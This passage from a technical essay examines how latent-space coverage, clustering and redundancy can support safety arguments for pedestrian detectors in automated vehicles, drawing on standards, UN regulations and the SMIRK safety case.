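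The conclusion depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently. Suppose each channel misses 60% of the obstacles in a hard slice that makes up 5% of the total, and about 1% of the rest. Each channel's average miss rate is still 4%, and the channels still fail independently within each slice. But the share of obstacles that all six miss is now 0.05 × 0.6⁶ = 0.23%, which gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, about 1,900 times the tolerable rate. Even with no other failures, the system would exceed the limit if all six channels missed one obstacle in 800,000. Direct testing would need about 2.5 million obstacle images without a joint miss to rule that out.

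The proposed statistical test for independence checks whether the pixels that determine one channel's answer are related to those that determine the other's. But two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a person in grey clothes on grey ballast. Comparing the channels' misses would be more convincing, preferably within slices of the data that are likely to be hard for both.

### Covering the map

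Some methods only check whether the tests have reached every part of the latent space. An early example is surprise adequacy, which measures how far a test image's layer activations in the tested network lie from those of the training images. In its distance-based form, the score is a/b, where a is the distance from the test image to the nearest training image of the class the network predicts, and b is the distance from that training image to the nearest one of any other class. An engineer can divide the range of scores into intervals and count how many contain a test image's score. However, images of a wheelchair and of a dazzling low sun may get the same score, so testing one would make the other look covered.

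Clusters of embeddings keep such cases apart if they lie in different parts of the space. De Candido (2023), in *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, clusters the embeddings of networks that predict lane changes from time series of traffic data. He argues that compact clusters are a desirable property, trains networks to produce them, and uses distances in the space to reject doubtful predictions. A coverage score could be built on such clusters:

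coverage = clusters that contain at least m test inputs / all clusters

This score depends heavily on the number of clusters. With 1,000 test images and m = 1, coverage can easily be 100% for ten clusters but can't exceed 10% for 10,000. The score also depends on the data that define the clusters. De Candido found that the difference between two public highway datasets reduced accuracy by up to 70%. A test set taken from the same dataset as the training data could reach 100% coverage without revealing such a drop.

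### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Huang and colleagues provide some evidence on this for neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate. They ran a coverage-guided test twice, starting from random images and then from images chosen by their own method. A failure here means a small change to an image that makes the classifier wrong:

| Dataset | Coverage, random start | Images with a failure | Coverage, chosen start | Images with a failure |
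|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 0.02% | 97.7% | 3.0% |
| Clothing | 94.6% | 15.3% | 91.5% | 48.5% |
| House numbers | 96.6% | 1.4% | 92.1% | 13.8% |
| Small photographs | 97.9% | 15.0% | 97.8% | 44.9% |
| Faces | 98.5% | 8.0% | 97.8% | 28.6% |

In every row, the test with slightly lower coverage found at least three times as many failures. A standard attack that ignores coverage found even more, with failures for 42% of the random digits and at least 95% of the random images in the other datasets. High neuron coverage is therefore not evidence that a test has found most of the failures.

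Surprise adequacy was no better a guide. Images chosen for high surprise were about as resistant to small changes as random ones, and they came from regions at most about half as dense. The test is slightly unfair, because surprise adequacy is meant to find images that the network already gets wrong. But Huang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which DeepGini, a simple measure of the classifier's uncertainty, was better at finding such images than various surprise and coverage measures.

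Cluster coverage might predict faults better than neuron coverage. To find out, an engineer could build many test sets of equal size but different coverage and count the distinct weaknesses each exposes. The sizes have to be equal because a larger test set tends to cover more clusters and find more faults.

### Do neighbours behave alike?

In the tested network's last layer, closeness does guarantee something. If the pedestrian score is w·z, the scores of two latent vectors z and z′ can differ by at most

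|w·z − w·z′| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖z − z′‖

If a linear classifier's weight vector has length 2 and two latent vectors are 0.1 apart, their scores differ by at most 0.2. But similar scores don't imply similar errors. If the latent vector of a pedestrian is close to that of a lamp post, both may get a low pedestrian score, which is correct for the lamp post but a miss for the pedestrian.

A separate encoder doesn't provide even this guarantee, because the detector never uses the encoder's latent vectors. Data from Huang and colleagues suggest that the encoder's neighbourhoods can be quite arbitrary. The team clustered the latent vectors of their variational autoencoders and measured how well the clusters matched the true classes, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect match). The scores were 0.57 for handwritten digits and 0.59 for clothing, but 0.17 for faces, 0.11 for small photographs and almost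 zero for house numbers. Street scenes are more like the last three. If a cell mixes all ten digits, its images have different correct labels, so a test result on one image is weak evidence about the others.

An engineer can test this assumption on her own detector by pairing each labelled pedestrian with its nearest neighbour in the latent space and counting how often the detector finds one but misses the other. If the detector misses 5% of pedestrians, this happens in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of random pairs. If it happens almost as often between nearest neighbours, the latent space is useless for predicting misses.

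### The child whom the encoder leaves out

Sometimes two images share a point in latent space because the encoder has discarded the only difference between them. Suppose two pictures of the same street are identical except that one has a child standing 60 metres ahead. She is 1.1 metres tall, so she is about 45 pixels high in a 2,048 by 1,024 image. Her bounding box fills roughly 800 of the 2.1 million pixels, or 0.04%.

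Suppose a distant child covers 0.04% of an image, and her pixels differ from the road by 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If a variational autoencoder leaves her out of its reconstruction, the mean squared error rises by 0.2² × 0.0004, or about 0.000016. If the error is already 0.01, it rises by less than 0.2%. An encoder that has only a few numbers for the whole scene will use them for the sky, the buildings and the road, so the images with and without the child can end up with the same embedding. Dong and colleagues report that their underwater encoder kept the essential features of objects and blurred the less important background. An encoder is likely to treat a distant child as background too.

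Suppose the test set contains 1,000 pictures of such streets, none with a child, and the detector makes no mistakes on them. The cell counts as covered, and the 3/n bound puts the detector's failure rate there below 0.3%. Outside a school, a fifth of such pictures might include a distant child. If the detector misses 80% of these children, it fails on 16% of the pictures. Smaller cells wouldn't help, because pictures with identical embeddings always fall into the same cell, nor would testing the decoded pictures, because the decoder would reconstruct the street without the child.

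Embedding a crop of each labelled person would preserve information about the child, because she would fill the crop. The engineer can also check whether the embeddings represent distant children at all by training a probe to detect them and testing it on new pictures. If the probe does no better than chance, coverage in this space is no evidence that the tests included distant children. Even if the probe succeeds, pictures with and without a distant child may differ so little, compared with pictures of different streets, that clustering ignores the difference. The engineer therefore still needs to count the children in the test set directly.

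## What can latent-space evidence contribute to a safety argument?

An engineer who has found a region of latent space where her detector often misses people still has to persuade an assessor that the remaining risk is acceptable. To do that, she needs to say what triggers the misses, how often the trigger occurs on the road and whether a remedy worked. If nobody can say what the inputs in the region have in common, the region can still show that misses are concentrated there and help to bound how many remain elsewhere, but it can't show what triggers them, and a remedy is much harder to check.

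### What standards and regulators require

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), covers hazards that occur when nothing has broken down. These hazards come from what the standard calls functional insufficiencies. For example, a camera and a network can both work as built and still miss a woman in dark clothes at dusk, because the network performs poorly at low contrast or because the developers left dusk out of the specification.

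The triggering condition here is the combination of her clothes and the fading light. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes the developers' task as finding as many triggering conditions as possible, making them safe, and keeping the number of unknown ones small. An unnamed region of latent space full of missed detections fits awkwardly into this scheme, because it gives developers no condition to make safe.

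*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a safety claim. ISO's summary of the draft lists data quality and completeness, architectural safeguards, and the evidence needed for the overall argument. The document doesn't focus on specific methods such as deep neural networks, so developers and assessors have to decide how far to trust a cluster of misses. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and began studying a working draft for a second edition of ISO 21448 in July.

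ISO standards are voluntary, but binding rules increasingly require a similar argument. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles already require manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The proposal for that regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires a documented safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after release.

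A companion regulation, provisionally No. 185, covers the approval of vehicles and is not yet in force as of December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified participating countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global rules set no single performance threshold, so a lot will depend on how assessors judge each manufacturer's argument.

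### Requirements for a pedestrian crossing

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) worked out what a safety argument would involve for a car approaching a British crossing in daylight. They derived 17 requirements from the rule that the car has to stop if a pedestrian is crossing. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector has to identify everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it. It may miss a person in at most one frame out of five, and it has to locate each person to within 50 centimetres.

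The 50 metres are meant to be a comfortable stopping distance from 60 km/h for a car that slows by 20 km/h every second. At that rate the car stops in three seconds, averaging 30 km/h, and covers only about 25 metres. The requirement is therefore stricter than this braking rate justifies, though the extra distance leaves room for a delay before braking.

Most of the other requirements concern the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Gauerhof and her co-authors checked JAAD, a public collection of street videos from North America and Eastern Europe, against these requirements. They found no British crossings, no fog, nobody running, and nobody with an umbrella or a waterproof jacket. Most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres.

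A search of the latent space could not have revealed these gaps, because misses can only cluster where the test set has images, and JAAD has none of people with umbrellas. Gauerhof and colleagues found them by comparing the dataset with a human-written list.

They also measured their detector's log-average miss rate in slices defined by size and occlusion. For fully visible people, the rate was 8.0% at a height of 100 to 200 pixels and 46.8% at 50 to 75 pixels. It reached 62.2% for people who appeared small and were more than three quarters hidden. Size and occlusion are easy to measure, and because they defined the slices, each weakness already had a clear description.

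The list's main weakness is its vagueness. Several items require a "sufficient range" of weather, pedestrians or distances without defining how much is sufficient.

### SMIRK's check for unfamiliar inputs

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) made these requirements more specific and presented a complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its ODD is limited to a rural road on a clear day, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for this small ODD, the safety case draws on 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

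SMIRK's radar first reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A YOLOv5 detector then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the detected object resembles the training data, to keep the car from braking for something that isn't a person. The check has four steps:

1. Cut out the detected object and stretch it to the average proportions of a pedestrian.
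2. Compress the result into 1,024 numbers and rebuild the picture from them.
3. Calculate the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt picture.
4. If the difference exceeds 0.004, reject the object and ignore it from then on.

The check measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the image, not where the image lies in latent space. Borg and colleagues first tried it on the whole image, but the background affected the result much more than the object did. The check was also unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

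They tested the system twice, each time with simulated characters and shapes that they had not used in training. The developers ran the internal test, and a separate team ran the verification. These are the numbers of errors within 80 metres:

| Test | False alarms without the check | False alarms with it | Misses without the check | Misses with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
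| Verification | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

In the internal test, the check removed nearly all the false alarms but caused 20 more misses. In the verification, it removed most of the false alarms, but misses rose fourteenfold.

More than 90% of the additional misses were in the slice labelled "males", where misses rose from 54 to 2,600, compared with a rise from 74 to 87 for females. But the label is misleading, because the only man in the verification data is a construction worker, while the people in the training data wore casual or business clothes. In the internal test, where the only man wore business-casual clothes, misses among males rose only from 99 to 109. The worker's clothes are therefore a much more likely explanation than his sex, although nobody tested this by changing only the clothes.

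With the check, SMIRK missed 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres overall, below the 7% limit. All the additional misses occurred within that range. If the three verification characters appear there about equally often, however, SMIRK missed the worker in about 8% of images, which is over the limit.

Under another requirement, as written, at most 1% of five-frame sequences may contain more than one miss. The observed figure was 2.3%, but the results table compares it with a limit of 3%. The safety case concludes that SMIRK met all its requirements. The most detailed analysis in the safety case covers children, though most of the misses among children occurred at more than 80 metres, outside the ODD.

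A miss in one frame doesn't always matter. In the full driving tests, SMIRK braked for the worker in all four scenarios in which he appeared, and again when the researchers varied each scenario slightly. But even if these eight runs were independent, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

### Doubts about context, evidence and inference

Burton and Herd use a distinction from earlier work on safety cases that helps locate such problems. Someone can doubt the context of a claim (whether its assumptions and definitions are right), the evidence for it (whether the measurements are sound and suitable), or the inference (whether the claim would follow even from perfect measurements).

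For SMIRK's check, the context includes the definition of "familiar", which is based on three simulated people. The evidence is the two tests. The inference is that an object the autoencoder reconstructs badly isn't a pedestrian, and the construction worker is a counterexample. More pictures of cubes and pyramids would strengthen the evidence but wouldn't fix the inference.

Burton and Herd apply the distinction to pedestrian recognition in general. They point out that it's hard to define an unfamiliar input when nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian. Their suggested remedies include requiring the system to detect all obstacles, human or not, and restricting the environment. They think current methods can't support a convincing safety argument if the environment, the task and the network are all poorly understood.

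### An argument with six links

A safety argument based on latent space might consist of six claims: misses cluster in one region, the cluster is pedestrians in dark clothes at dusk, that condition causes the misses, there are no other such clusters, we know how often the condition occurs, and retraining fixed the problem. If nobody can say what the misses in the cluster have in common, the second claim fails and the third has no condition to refer to. The other four can still be made in some form, but the last two, about frequency and retraining, become much weaker.

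Suppose the engineer found the region in old recordings and then labelled 10,000 pedestrians from new drives. The numbers are invented:

| Pedestrians in the new recordings | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| In the region, dark clothes at dusk | 200 | 36 |
| In the region, other | 50 | 9 |
| Outside the region, dark clothes at dusk | 800 | 24 |
| Outside the region, other | 8,950 | 131 |

The easiest claim to support is that misses cluster in the region, and it doesn't require a name for the region. The detector missed 45 of the 250 people there, or 18%, compared with 2% overall. This is good evidence because the engineer drew the region's borders before she made the new recordings. In the old ones, the rate would be high partly because she had searched for a region with a high rate. The main remaining doubt is that the 250 images could show the same 20 people repeatedly.

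To support the region's name, people who don't know which pedestrians the detector missed should label clothing and light both inside and outside the region. The name looks convincing because four fifths of the people in the region fit it, but most of the people who fit it are outside the region, where the detector misses only 3% of them. The detector misses 60 in 1,000, or 6%, of all people in dark clothes at dusk.

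The safety argument must keep using the 6% figure, because that figure applies to a condition an assessor can recognise. The engineer should also look for what distinguishes the 200 people in the region from the 800 outside it, such as a dark hedge behind them. Applying the region's 18% to everyone in dark clothes at dusk would be an invalid inference, however accurate the labels are.

To show that the condition causes the misses, the engineer has to change it while keeping the rest of the scene the same. She could film the same actors in the same places, in dark and light clothes, by day and at dusk. If the detector misses the actors 6% of the time in dark clothes at dusk and 1% of the time in each of the other three combinations, the combination of dark clothes and dusk causes the extra misses. If she can't stage the scenes, she can compare pedestrians who differ in the condition but are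 otherwise similar. Gannamaneni and his colleagues used this kind of matching when they found that one simulated character had appeared mostly in difficult situations.

Without a name for the region, she doesn't know what to change on the street. She could move latent vectors into the region and see whether the pedestrian score falls. That would be evidence about how the network computes the score, but she still couldn't infer which scenes lead the network to place a pedestrian in that region.

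No search can establish that there are no other clusters. In the experiments with planted causes, no method did well on causes behind fewer than 5% of the failures. The engineer can make a weaker claim instead. Outside the region and the named condition, the detector missed 131 of 8,950 people, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.7%. If a hidden cluster contains a share s of these people and the detector misses a fraction r of them, then

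s · r ≤ 0.017

A cluster in which the detector misses half the people could therefore hold at most 3.4% of all the people. This limit doesn't depend on names, but it applies only to streets and people like those in the recordings. For example, SMIRK's developers could not have found its problem with the construction worker in data without one.

The engineer can more easily establish how often the condition occurs when it has a name. She can use sunset times and counts of people on the street, neither of which depends on the detector, and then reweight the miss rates for winter or for another city.

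To estimate what share of pedestrians fall in an unnamed region of latent space, a safety engineer has to run an encoder on recorded drives and count the labelled pedestrians inside the region. She has little basis for predicting that share in another season or city.

Finally, to claim that retraining fixed the problem, the engineer needs new test images of people in dark clothes at dusk. The 3/n bound gives the number she needs if the retrained detector misses none of them. She also has to check that the detector hasn't become unacceptably worse at detecting other people.

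If the region has no name, she can only pick recordings whose embeddings fall inside it. Retraining also moves the points in the detector's own latent space, so the old region may empty even though the detector still misses the same people. Using a separate, fixed encoder avoids this, as does comparing the old and new detectors on the same labelled people, as long as neither was trained on them.

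### Understanding, operating data and redundancy

Even with all six links in place, the argument would not satisfy Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) for systems whose failures must be extremely rare. They hold that testing alone can't give very high confidence. For conventional critical systems, engineers also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, because a learned system's behaviour comes from training and its inner workings are opaque.

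Bloomfield and Rushby have a strong case. Knowing that a detector misses people in dark clothes at dusk is useful, but it explains little about how the detector works. A bound of 1.7% is also far above the one in a billion that critical systems require. They therefore want to trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards and diverse backups. They concede that a guard for a car often needs machine learning itself, because it has to perceive the road. They still need to know whether the guard and the detector fail in the same situations.

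Another approach is to rely on operating data, such as the 271 million driverless miles that Waymo has reported. This has an advantage over any test set because every condition counts in proportion to how often the cars met it, including conditions that nobody thought to name. The new UN rules will also require manufacturers to monitor and report performance after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

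But a good record applies to other roads only if failures don't depend heavily on conditions that may change. Suppose two fleets each have ten serious failures in 100 million miles. The first fleet's failures have nothing to do with the weather. Eight of the second fleet's occurred in fog, which made up 1% of its miles. If both move to a region with fog on 10% of miles, the first can still expect ten failures over the same distance, while the second can expect about 82.

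The operators therefore need to know how concentrated the failures are, even if they don't need to know why. An unnamed region of the latent space could help with this. If a growing share of the images from a new city falls into regions where the detector failed in the past, the old record is a poor guide to its performance there. The old record is also a poor guide after a major software update, because most of the miles were driven with an earlier version.

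Redundant sensors and monitors can make up for weaknesses that nobody has identified, but the way engineers combine them matters. SMIRK brakes only if the radar, the detector and the autoencoder all agree. Each added check reduces needless braking but creates another way to miss someone. Borg and colleagues accepted this because a driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but has almost no chance to counteract sudden braking. A driverless car has nobody to brake for a missed pedestrian. If it brakes whenever any one sensor reports a person, it will miss fewer people but brake needlessly more often.

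As with the freight train's six channels, how much rarer depends on whether the sensors miss the same people. In the invented recordings, the camera missed 200 of 10,000 pedestrians. If a radar misses 5% of all pedestrians and its misses are unrelated to the camera's, it should miss about ten of those 200. If it misses 60 of them, the two sensors share a weakness, and the chance that both miss someone is six times what the engineer would have calculated by assuming their misses were unrelated. She can count the shared misses without naming any latent dimension. If 50 of the 60 lie in one region of latent space, she also knows which recordings to examine first.
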